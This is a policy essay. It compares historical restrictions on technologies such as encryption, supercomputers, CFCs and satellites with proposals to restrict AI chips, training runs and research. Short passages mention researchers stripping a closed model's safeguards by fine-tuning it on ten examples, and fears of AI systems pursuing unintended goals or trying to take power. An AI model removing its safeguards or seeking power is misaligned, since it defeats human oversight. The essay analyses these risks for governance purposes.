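| Case | Who could make or use it | Target | Chokepoint | Detection | Substitutes | Years in force | Ending |
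|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British artisans and machinery | many workshops and skilled workers | emigration, machines, plans | ports | customs searches, consuls, informers | Belgian and other foreign machines | 1719–1824 (artisans), 1696–1843 (machinery) | repeal |
| Recombinant DNA | university and company laboratories | risky experiments | federal grants | laboratories' own reports | private money | since 1976 | relaxation from 1978 |
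| Encryption | academics, programmers, software firms | exports, some research and patents | none that lasted | licence applications, investigations | foreign products, published code | main limits until 2000 | relaxation |
| Supercomputers | a few makers, later many | exports above a speed limit | makers' parts and support | licences, inspections | clusters, ordinary workstations | speed limits since 1992 | repeated relaxation |
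| Synthetic drugs | tens of thousands of chemical companies, illegal laboratories | making and selling | precursors, weakly | seizures, forensic tests | new compounds | since 1986 for similar drugs (US) | none; widened |
| Heritable genome editing | many laboratories, thousands of IVF clinics | pregnancies with edited embryos | clinics | licensing, trial registers, journalists | embryo selection | since the 1990s in some countries, 2015 in the US | none |
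| AI chips | a few suppliers, many AI developers | chips, chipmaking machines, rented computing | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML | company records, investigations | domestic, rented and smuggled chips | since 2022 | none; widened and relaxed |
| AI models | developers in several countries | foreign use of two hosted models | the developer | checks on users | open-weight models | 12–30 June 2026 | executive reversal |

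### What went with a restriction that held

Five features seem likely to help a restriction hold: a physical input, few suppliers, violations that officials can see, weak demand, and agreement among governments and professions. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, so eight cases leave most of them unobserved. Comparisons within a single case are more informative because most of the law and circumstances stay the same while one or two features change.

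British smugglers charged a much higher premium for bulky machines than for small ones, so the ban raised prices more for machines that were hard to hide, though it stopped neither trade. Being physical does not by itself make a technology easy to control. Fentanyl is physical, but traffickers can send it by mail and tens of thousands of companies could make it.

The number of suppliers probably matters more. Controls on supercomputers weakened once many companies sold workstations that could do much of the same work. Workstations were also smaller and cheaper, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of having many suppliers.

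Know-how can also be a chokepoint. Lewis thinks export controls usually backfire, but counts those on designs for military jet engine components among the few successes, and says they covered know-how as much as products. Britain also tried to restrict know-how, but Samuel Slater could carry what he needed in his head. Building a jet engine probably requires the combined skill of many specialists, so no single emigrant could take it all abroad.

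Britain's 2016 drug law closed the shops that police could see from the street, but the trade continued in prisons, where it was easier to hide. Visibility accounts for much of that difference. Bans on heritable editing have held even though edited children are also hard to spot. Restrictions can hold despite poor detection if few people want to break them. Demand may also help explain why doctors took mitochondrial replacement abroad but not embryo editing.

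Agreements among governments work best on lawful businesses. China's class ban reduced direct shipments of fentanyl, but the traders switched to precursors. Gallagher and colleagues find that cooperative arrangements, in which states share a technology under agreed rules and inspections, were weaker than some would have liked but more stable and successful than attempts to deny technology to rivals. One reason may be that a country with access to the technology has something to lose by cheating.

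Professions can help enforce restrictions when the work needs people with a licence or a reputation. He Jiankui had to deceive the doctors who implanted his embryos. Cryptographers, however, mostly disagreed with the National Security Agency, and when Xerox agreed to hold back a paper, a single dissenter with a copy published it anyway.

The kind of substitute available seems to explain more of the outcomes in the table than any of these features. A foreign encryption program, a cluster of workstations and a new opioid all gave people the ability the state wanted to withhold. Embryo selection, by contrast, lets most couples at risk have a healthy child without editing DNA. A ban is much easier to maintain when the people it restricts have a lawful alternative they like nearly as well.

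### Routes to repeal and relaxation

Most restrictions ended or loosened for several reasons at once, and most left something behind.

| Restriction | What ended or loosened it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| British ban on emigration, 1824 | evidence that it failed and kept artisans abroad; free-trade MPs | the ban on exporting machinery |
| British ban on machinery exports, 1843 | foreign makers, lobbying by machine makers | nothing |
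| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1978–82 | evidence of low risk, pressure from scientists | compulsory rules for institutions with federal money |
| Encryption exports, 2000 | foreign products, lobbying, a bill in Congress, fear of losing in court | reviews, reports and some licences |
| Supercomputer limits, 1992–2002 | faster ordinary machines, complaints from makers | a higher limit |
| AI Diffusion Framework, 2025 | lobbying, complaints from allies, executive reversal | the controls on China |
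| H20 and H200 chips, 2025–26 | lobbying, executive reversal | case-by-case licences |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | the company's promises, executive reversal | the power to reimpose the order |

Foreign sales of a restricted technology rarely ended the restriction until a domestic lobby used them to argue against it. Belgian textile machines and foreign encryption products were on sale for years before the British and American governments gave way. Foreign competition gave domestic firms a grievance, but they and their allies needed years to win enough votes.

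Nvidia needed much less foreign competition to get its export restriction lifted than British machine makers had. Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia's chips in 2025, but Jensen Huang only had to persuade the President. The administration reversed its H20 decision in about three months and its order on Anthropic's models in 18 days. Parliament lifted its ban on machinery exports 19 years after it let artisans emigrate. An executive can also reimpose a restriction just as quickly, so a firm that wins this way has less security than one that wins a vote in the legislature.

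No court ended any of these restrictions, though the risk of losing a case probably influenced officials in the encryption dispute. A legal obstacle can also lead to a broader rule. After the American class ban on fentanyl variants, for example, prosecutors no longer had to prove in every trial that a variant was similar to a controlled drug.

Recombinant DNA was the only case in which officials relaxed controls mainly because of evidence that the risk was low. In the other cases, they usually relaxed controls on technologies that at least some of them still considered dangerous. For example, they raised the supercomputer limits because ordinary computers had passed them, though nuclear weapons design remained as worrying as before. The end of a restriction therefore doesn't by itself show whether the danger was exaggerated or the rule had stopped working.

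Governments widened restrictions when new substitutes appeared and no strong lawful industry wanted repeal, most clearly with synthetic drugs. The United States has both relaxed and widened its controls on AI chips. It began licensing sales of the H200, then extended the controls to rented computing power in November 2026. This mix is understandable because the chip industry has powerful lawful companies and security officials have good evidence of evasion.

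When governments relaxed restrictions, the rules they kept were usually narrower and aimed at the buyers officials feared most. These rules also kept the licensing system in place, which made it easier to tighten controls later.

### A check on satellites

We can test these patterns on two more cases, though not blindly, because their outcomes are well known. Commercial satellites are large, few companies make them, and launches are easy to see. But foreign companies also made them, and American manufacturers wanted to export. Based on the patterns, we would expect strict controls to eventually give way to narrower ones.

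The United States controlled commercial satellites as weapons from 1976, apart from a break between 1996 and 1998. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) traces the end of the break to the failures of two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, allegedly helped the Chinese work out why the rockets had failed. Their export licences didn't cover data about the rockets, and officials worried that the advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress put satellites back on the munitions list in its defence act for fiscal 1999.

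The act also took away the President's power to remove them. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), satellites and related items became the only goods with civilian uses that the law required officials to control as weapons. The law required manufacturers to guard the table that had held a satellite in Russia, even after workers had moved the satellite onto the rocket. Yet it didn't require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

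From 2002 the French company Alcatel advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the American arms export rules. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share doubled from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05.

The Departments of Defense and State concluded that foreign suppliers had made the control ineffective for many satellites. They also objected that a strict control can leave officials knowing less about what other countries are building, because foreign manufacturers that avoid American parts no longer have to ask for American licences.

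Hoffner doubts that the foreign satellites did much damage. The industry records revenue at launch, usually at least three years after the order, so part of the decline came from orders placed before the law changed. The collapse of the dot-com boom also bankrupted satellite operators. By 2013 the American share had reached 69 per cent, while the strict rules still applied. The most successful "ITAR-free" model contained American parts, whose makers had failed to get licences.

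Hoffner seems right that the rules didn't ruin the industry, but the recovery doesn't show they were harmless, because the share might have been higher without them. In a government survey published in 2014, companies blamed export controls for $988 million to $2 billion in lost foreign sales from 2009 to 2012. The companies made these estimates themselves, and many wanted the rules relaxed.

Congress gave the President back his authority in a law he signed in January 2013. Most of the new rules took effect in November 2014 and moved many commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list. China remained an exception. One commenter asked the Commerce Department to let foreign satellites go to China without a licence if no more than 25 per cent of their content was American. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security refused in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations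 (EAR)* (2014) and kept the limit at zero.

Hoffner thinks the embargo on China, shrinking defence budgets and a growing commercial market made the rest of the relaxation politically possible. So the embargo may have been a condition of the reform as well as a remnant of the old rules. The government has continued to loosen the rules for its allies. In October 2024 it removed licence requirements for certain spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and Britain, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Space Export Control Rules Offer Regulatory Relief*. Daily Journal's *U.S. space export controls* reports that further exemptions were still only proposals in early 2026.

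### A check on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production under a treaty called the Montreal Protocol. They later strengthened the treaty, and a worldwide ban on making CFCs for most uses took effect in 2010.

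The Montreal Protocol has done very well compared with the other cases. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara report in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (2020) that by 2009 governments had phased out consumption of 98 per cent of the chemicals they had agreed to control. They list several possible reasons: a manageable number of sources, profitable alternatives, money from richer countries, and members' willingness to revise the treaty as they learned more.

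The alternatives changed what the restricted firms wanted. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how leading chemical companies first opposed a binding treaty and later supported it. DuPont was the world's dominant CFC producer, but its CFC business was becoming less profitable. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international regulation offered DuPont and a few others new and more profitable markets. They also attribute the change in position to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Britain's machine makers had no such reason to support a ban, because they had no substitute to sell to foreign customers.

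The treaty's weak point was detection. Countries report their own production, and after 2010 they reported that production for the banned uses had ended. Scientists found the violation by measuring the air, which was not officially part of the treaty's enforcement.

Two networks measured one of the gases, CFC-11, at 13 remote sites. Old foam and cooling equipment still leaked it, but without new production its concentration should have fallen faster each year. By 2013 it was falling more slowly. Scientists knew roughly how fast the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, so they could calculate how much new gas would explain the difference. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA)'s *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature’s 18 February 2021* (2021) gives their estimates.

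| Period | World emissions of CFC-11 (tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 or 2018 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The world figures have a margin of error of about 10,000 tonnes. Researchers used wind data to trace polluted air that reached two stations in eastern Asia back to its source. Much of the extra CFC-11 came from the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient of CFC-11, had risen there too. Leaking old foam wouldn't explain that, so the researchers suspected new production.

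Scientists announced the global increase in CFC-11 emissions in 2018, about five years after it began. China then renewed its inspections and enforcement, and emissions fell sharply by the following year, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. The page describes the increase as the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

The recovery is incomplete. Illegal producers may have left between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in new products, mostly insulating foam, from which it will escape slowly. Scientists couldn't locate the source of the remaining increase in emissions because their monitoring network has gaps. The treaty also allows companies to make CFCs as raw material for other chemicals, as long as they use them up. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product and feedstock production*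 (2024) found signs that unreported production of this kind is growing.

The CFC case supports the idea that a good lawful substitute helps a ban hold. But some producers cheated even though profitable substitutes were available. The authorities might have missed them if CFC-11 had not spread through the whole atmosphere and stayed there, and few technologies leave such widespread and lasting evidence.

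As with drugs, the substitutes caused problems of their own. The first replacements, HCFCs, also damage the ozone layer, though less. Developed countries largely phased them out by 2020, and developing countries have until 2030, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. Other replacements, HFCs, spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to restrict them too. The treaty expanded because its members could agree on each new chemical, whereas drug laws expanded mostly because sellers kept evading them.

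### Technologies that nobody remembers

Most of these cases are American or British, and they are well known because people fought over them and left records. The same few cases also recur in arguments about AI. Leung studied American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, and Lewis discusses satellites, encryption and fast computers. When several writers draw similar lessons from overlapping cases, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

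A biased sample can greatly change the apparent success rate. Suppose governments tried to restrict 100 technologies and succeeded with 60. If historians recorded only 10 of the successes but 30 of the 40 failures, because the failures were more visible, the success rate in the record would be 25 per cent instead of 60.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, tries to correct for this in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) by listing possible cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked valuable at the time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states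 undertook or considered ended without a weapon.

Maas argues that people easily misread such cases because, once a government has dropped a project, later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked. He accepts that governments sometimes did drop projects because of cost or technical doubt. In other cases the reason was political infighting, and in a few it was concern about risk, treaties or public opinion.

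Maas's list makes restraint look more common, but most of the abandoned projects belonged to governments. A government that cancels its own bomber doesn't have to find or punish anyone. Maas says strong ownership by a single institution seems to have helped, as did a long and uncertain path to profit. His list is therefore better evidence that governments can restrain themselves than that they can restrain many private developers.

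One of his private cases, mechanised sawmills in England, is more relevant. Investors neglected the mills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Uncertainty about the law can apparently deter lawful investors even without enforcement, though it would do little to deter smugglers.

AI Impacts looked for cases where people had a strong incentive to use a technology and held back. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger:

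- Geoengineering, here mainly reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
- Many countries banned nuclear power or regulated it heavily. Korzekwa says that safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for Covid until several vaccines had already won approval.

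Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that defied regulators and infected volunteers would lose its standing among doctors, which might hurt it more than a fine. But norms can change quickly. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a 2006 paper on reflecting sunlight, the number of research papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in about two years.

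The nuclear study suggests that restricting a technology's use at home may slow it far more than restricting its export, though it also does much more harm to the country that imposes the restriction. Technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. When public opposition and regulation slowed the construction of nuclear plants after about 1970, companies had fewer chances to learn and costs rose. Britain's machinery laws and the American limits on encryption and computers restricted exports but left people at home free to use and improve the technology, and its progress eventually made the limits obsolete.

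Korzekwa has a serious doubt about all three cases. Society might have gained trillions of dollars, but it isn't clear that any company or official could have captured much of it. Pfizer, for example, might not have earned more by finishing its vaccine two months earlier. If nobody in a position to act was strongly tempted, the cases provide less evidence about resisting temptation.

Whether enforcement looks successful also depends on how researchers define the case. AI Impacts lists recreational drugs and CFCs among plausible examples of restraint, though it hasn't investigated them. Enforcement against synthetic drugs has failed to stop traffickers, but it appears to have kept large pharmaceutical companies from developing drugs for pleasure, which could presumably earn them a lot of money. This suggests that bans restrain established companies much better than people who already work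 outside the law.

AI Impacts chose cases because people held back, and most histories of export controls are about disputes, so researchers can't use either to estimate how often restrictions succeed. They would need a list of technologies made before the outcomes were known, such as the 14 categories of emerging technology that the Commerce Department said in November 2018 it might control. Gallagher and colleagues examined five technologies from that list in 2023 and judged that controls to deny access were both feasible and desirable only for hypersonic weapons, and only if the aim was to limit how many countries got them. Those judgements were partly subjective, but researchers could now follow all 14 categories and record which ones the government restricted, which ones spread anyway, and which ones nobody pursued.

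## The dispute over what these precedents mean for AI

Nuclear controls relied on a material that only a few plants could make, and even fewer companies can supply advanced AI chips. But encryption and fast computers became so common that restricting them stopped making much difference. People who disagree about restricting AI can therefore each point to a precedent. Some want to restrict AI at chokepoints such as chip supply while these exist. Others would restrict it only long enough to prepare defences, and others would build defences without relying on restriction.

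### The case for acting while there are chokepoints

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a nonproliferation policy for AI with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They want to keep terrorists and other malicious groups from getting AI that could help them cause a catastrophe. Helen Toner summarises the plan's three parts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would stop those models from helping attackers.

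Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, rejects the plan but accepts most of the reasoning behind it. Future models may make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new disease, some people will certainly try, and a single success could kill millions. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each group with such a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 per cent with ten groups and 63 per cent with a thousand.

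One objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Belfield (2024) replies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Each type of sensitive equipment that the main nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield also thinks a regulator could focus on the 5 to 10 companies that can afford the largest training runs. If past growth continued, the largest run in 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide.

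Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, would go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress towards AI much smarter than humans. They fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers never intended, and that this could cause human extinction.

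The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to do 10^22 operations and five years to do 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for breaking the ban.

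Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead, and might help authoritarian governments. They agree that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but think superintelligence is dangerous enough to be an exception. A halt by one country wouldn't last long. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, and that a joint pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

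### How quickly a smaller actor catches up

Toner mainly objects that once someone has built a model with a particular ability, building another with the same ability gets much cheaper every year. She distinguishes the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time, from a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox. Chip controls can limit who competes at the frontier, because that takes a huge number of chips. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

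Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion to reach some ability, and the cost of reaching it then falls by a factor of f each year. After t years the cost is $1 billion divided by f^t. An actor with $10 million can afford it once f^t equals 100, so the delay is ln(100)/ln(f) years.

The last column of the table shows how much longer the actor would have to wait if a restriction made its costs ten times higher.

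| Yearly fall in cost (f) | Years to catch up with 1/100 of the budget | Extra years if costs are ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

The value of 3 is close to a published estimate. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI used over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to measure progress in algorithms. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. Across that interval, the smaller actor would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years to catch up.

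Comparing individual models gives a rough check. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations. Twenty-one months later, DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat it on most standard tests after training with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixfold reduction, or about 2.8-fold per year. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and V3 was unusually efficient.

The values of 6 and 16 are assumptions, but they needn't come from algorithms alone. If costs fall threefold a year and the smaller actor's budget doubles each year, the effect is the same as an f of 6. The fast end of Ho's interval combined with a budget that triples each year gives about 16. Chips also get cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a fall in hardware costs of roughly 30 per cent a year, which would raise an f of 2.8 to about 4. It also cites falls of 9 to 900 times a year,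 but these are in the price of running a finished model and are weak evidence about the cost of training one.

A price markup alone does not delay buyers for long. Buyers in China have paid smugglers about 50 per cent extra for restricted chips. Even if this raised the whole cost of training by half, it would delay them by only four or five months, assuming that cost falls threefold each year (f = 3).

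The calculation leaves out several things that could matter more than the exact value of f:

- **Secrecy:** the smaller actor benefits from better algorithms only if it learns about them or invents its own. Leaks and distillation can also make catching up cheaper than the formula suggests.
- **Talent:** money can't immediately buy engineers who know how to train a large model.
- **Chip access:** a restricted buyer may be unable to get enough chips at any price.
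- **A moving frontier:** when the smaller actor reaches the old ability, the leader has usually moved well beyond it. This matters in a contest between states, and it may give defenders better tools, but it doesn't make the old ability any less dangerous.

Most people also don't have to train a model, because they can wait for a well-funded developer to publish one. This is why open-weight models have trailed the best models by months, whereas the delays in the table are years long.

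### Restricting research as well as chips

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on training. Scher and colleagues' two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. If algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, after 4.2 years a run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as one the ban now forbids.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts revise the threshold whenever a model reaches the same test results with less computation. Governments would have to keep lowering this threshold, whereas they kept raising the supercomputer limits as ordinary machines improved. The AI threshold would cover more developers every year and eventually reach clusters a university department could afford.

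Scher and colleagues would instead slow algorithmic progress by restricting research. This is much harder to enforce than a restriction on chips or models. Officials can count chips and give orders to a company that hosts a model, but a new training method can start as one person's idea and may take very few chips to test.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the proposed agreement would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

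There is still some hope of restricting AI research, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Researchers need far more chips to find out which ideas work at scale, and this makes the researchers easier to detect. There are also fairly few of them. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people whose work matters for advanced AI, though the number could range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted.

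Scher lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying a research ban. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, like the American financial regulator, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines it collects. International auditors could work inside AI companies full time, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report violations without revealing trade secrets, but someone would have to make sure the company showed it all the code and couldn't trick it. Some of these methods aren't ready to use, and Scher warns that others may turn out to be undesirable.

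A ban might still work fairly well without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would lengthen a catch-up time of 4.2 years to 42 years. The 42-year figure is probably too optimistic, because the remaining researchers would choose the most promising ideas. AI systems may also soon do much of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people. But governments could monitor AI systems closely without invading anyone's privacy.

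The closest American precedent is the "born classified" rule for nuclear data. It was easier to enforce, because in 1946 almost everyone who knew the subject worked for the government or its contractors. That wasn't true of cryptography, where the National Security Agency failed to get a similar rule.

### Using the delay to prepare

Toner doesn't oppose all restriction. She calls the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. They could help power companies and hospitals repair their software, stockpile protective equipment and detect disease outbreaks sooner.

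Developers can lengthen this period by delaying publication of the weights of their most advanced models, a delay Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by learning to predict dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices real help in making known biological threats. Toner concluded that the period for preparing against this had already begun.

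In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that restricting AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear. They point out that restriction blocks good uses along with harmful ones, and urge governments to also reduce the harm that AI would do at any given level of capability and availability.

Supporters of stricter controls can object that this may not leave enough time. Toner partly agrees. She wouldn't be optimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years, and someone could also find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much more dangerous. She also doesn't think adaptation would work against an AI system that tried to take power itself, since people have no experience adapting to that. Her argument therefore doesn't address the main concern of Scher and colleagues, which is the most advanced systems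 rather than the spread of older ones.

Another problem is that people may not use the time a delay gives them well. The export limits on encryption delayed its spread for years, but their main effect was to leave ordinary users less secure. Anthropic had a better plan for using a delay when it gave Mythos 5 only to partners who would use it to repair software.

### The case against relying on restriction

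In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should reject nonproliferation and concentrate on resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and they consider the cost of training insignificant for states and rich organisations. As that cost falls, enforcing a restriction would require increasingly intrusive surveillance.

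Critics of restriction also think it creates dangers. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model can affect thousands of products, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A government that relies on secrecy may also be badly prepared when someone steals a model's weights. And if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees can study them closely. But governments could address this last problem by requiring companies to give outside researchers access to the models without publishing the weights.

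Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an attacker still needs materials and equipment to make a biological weapon, and that restricting these helps whether or not the attacker uses AI. On hacking, they think tools that find software flaws usually help defenders more than attackers. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), gives the example of automated testing programs, which have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these programs, and software companies use them to find and fix flaws in their own products.

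This example applies best to companies that can fix their software quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are poorly defended, and that an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for a large organisation to adopt it. They also recall that, in the early days of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could shut down leading websites.

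The follow-up considers a government measure more "extraordinary" if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as fairly modest, but doubt that restriction can keep dangerous abilities scarce for more than a few months. They cite encryption, a digital technology that the government tried to restrict before having to give up. They attribute this partly to court rulings, although the courts never settled whether the controls were legal.

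Critics also challenge supporters of restriction to specify where it would stop. Scher and colleagues give numerical limits, but these would probably have to become stricter over time.

Gomes argues that limits on open-weight models can make AI less safe by pushing people towards services that nobody supervises. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 per cent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. This shows that people evade office rules, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if a government restricted the publication of weights.

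His evidence on safeguards is more relevant. Researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's closed models by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents, through a service OpenAI offered to customers. Keeping weights secret therefore doesn't guarantee the safeguards will hold. Still, a company can monitor its customers and close such a service, which nobody can do for a model on a stranger's computer.

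Gomes would control open models by building checks into the chips that run them and creating an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. His alternative therefore also depends on a few companies continuing to make most of the chips.

The most serious difficulty for those who favor resilience over restriction is that governments have done little to improve resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that improving it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Supporters of restriction might reply that they prefer it for this reason.

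### Which precedent fits which kind of AI

Vermeer's RAND study compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concludes that the best model depends on what AI turns out to be like:

- If it is very dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical equipment, an international system like the nuclear one may suit it.
- If the risks are small, governments could leave it mostly to the kind of loose governance that the internet has.
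- If it is very dangerous but easy to get, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better model.

He advises caution about copying the controls on encryption. He also thinks governance works better when people agree on norms and when governments cooperate with companies.

If Toner is right, the same ability may move from one of these categories to another. Nuclear-style controls may suit an ability that costs $1 billion to reach, but they won't suit it if a small company can reach it four years later. Genetic engineering isn't a reassuring model for that later stage, because the American rules covered private firms only if they volunteered or their city required them to comply. Vermeer also chose his four cases largely because influential people were already using them in arguments about AI, so they aren't a neutral sample.

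*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often object that AI is a general technology with many civilian uses, that private companies develop it, and that it is hard to detect. Hatz replies that most uses of the comparison don't require the two technologies to be very similar. Researchers take concepts from it for describing rivalry between states, learn from policies that failed, and come to see ambitious proposals as worth discussing.

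Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. They suggest that states might not try to dominate the world with superintelligence if they expected rivals to sabotage the attempt. This could work even if AI chips have little in common with uranium, but states would have to notice each other's projects in time to sabotage them.

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A halt to AI development could meet the same objection, since a country that is behind may see the halt as a way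 to keep it behind.

Hatz's review covers only English-language works that drew lessons from a nuclear case, so it probably leaves out many people who consider the nuclear comparison useless. We therefore can't use it to judge how good the comparison is overall.

### Where the sides part

One disagreement is about how concentrated advanced AI will stay. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, according to figures Gomes cites. This supports Belfield's view that a few governments could control the largest training runs. He accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved enough, if developers learned to spread a training run over many distant sites, or if larger runs stopped producing better models. Even if none of this happens, concentration at the frontier won't keep older abilities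 scarce.

The sides also disagree about how much harm one capable actor could do. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and cite a survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such numbers are personal guesses, because nobody has a record of similar events or a reliable model to base them on. They don't want governments to restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a fair criticism of the numbers, but a government that decides not to restrict AI is also guessing about the risk. If the harm could be permanent, governments can't wait for a record of similar events before deciding.

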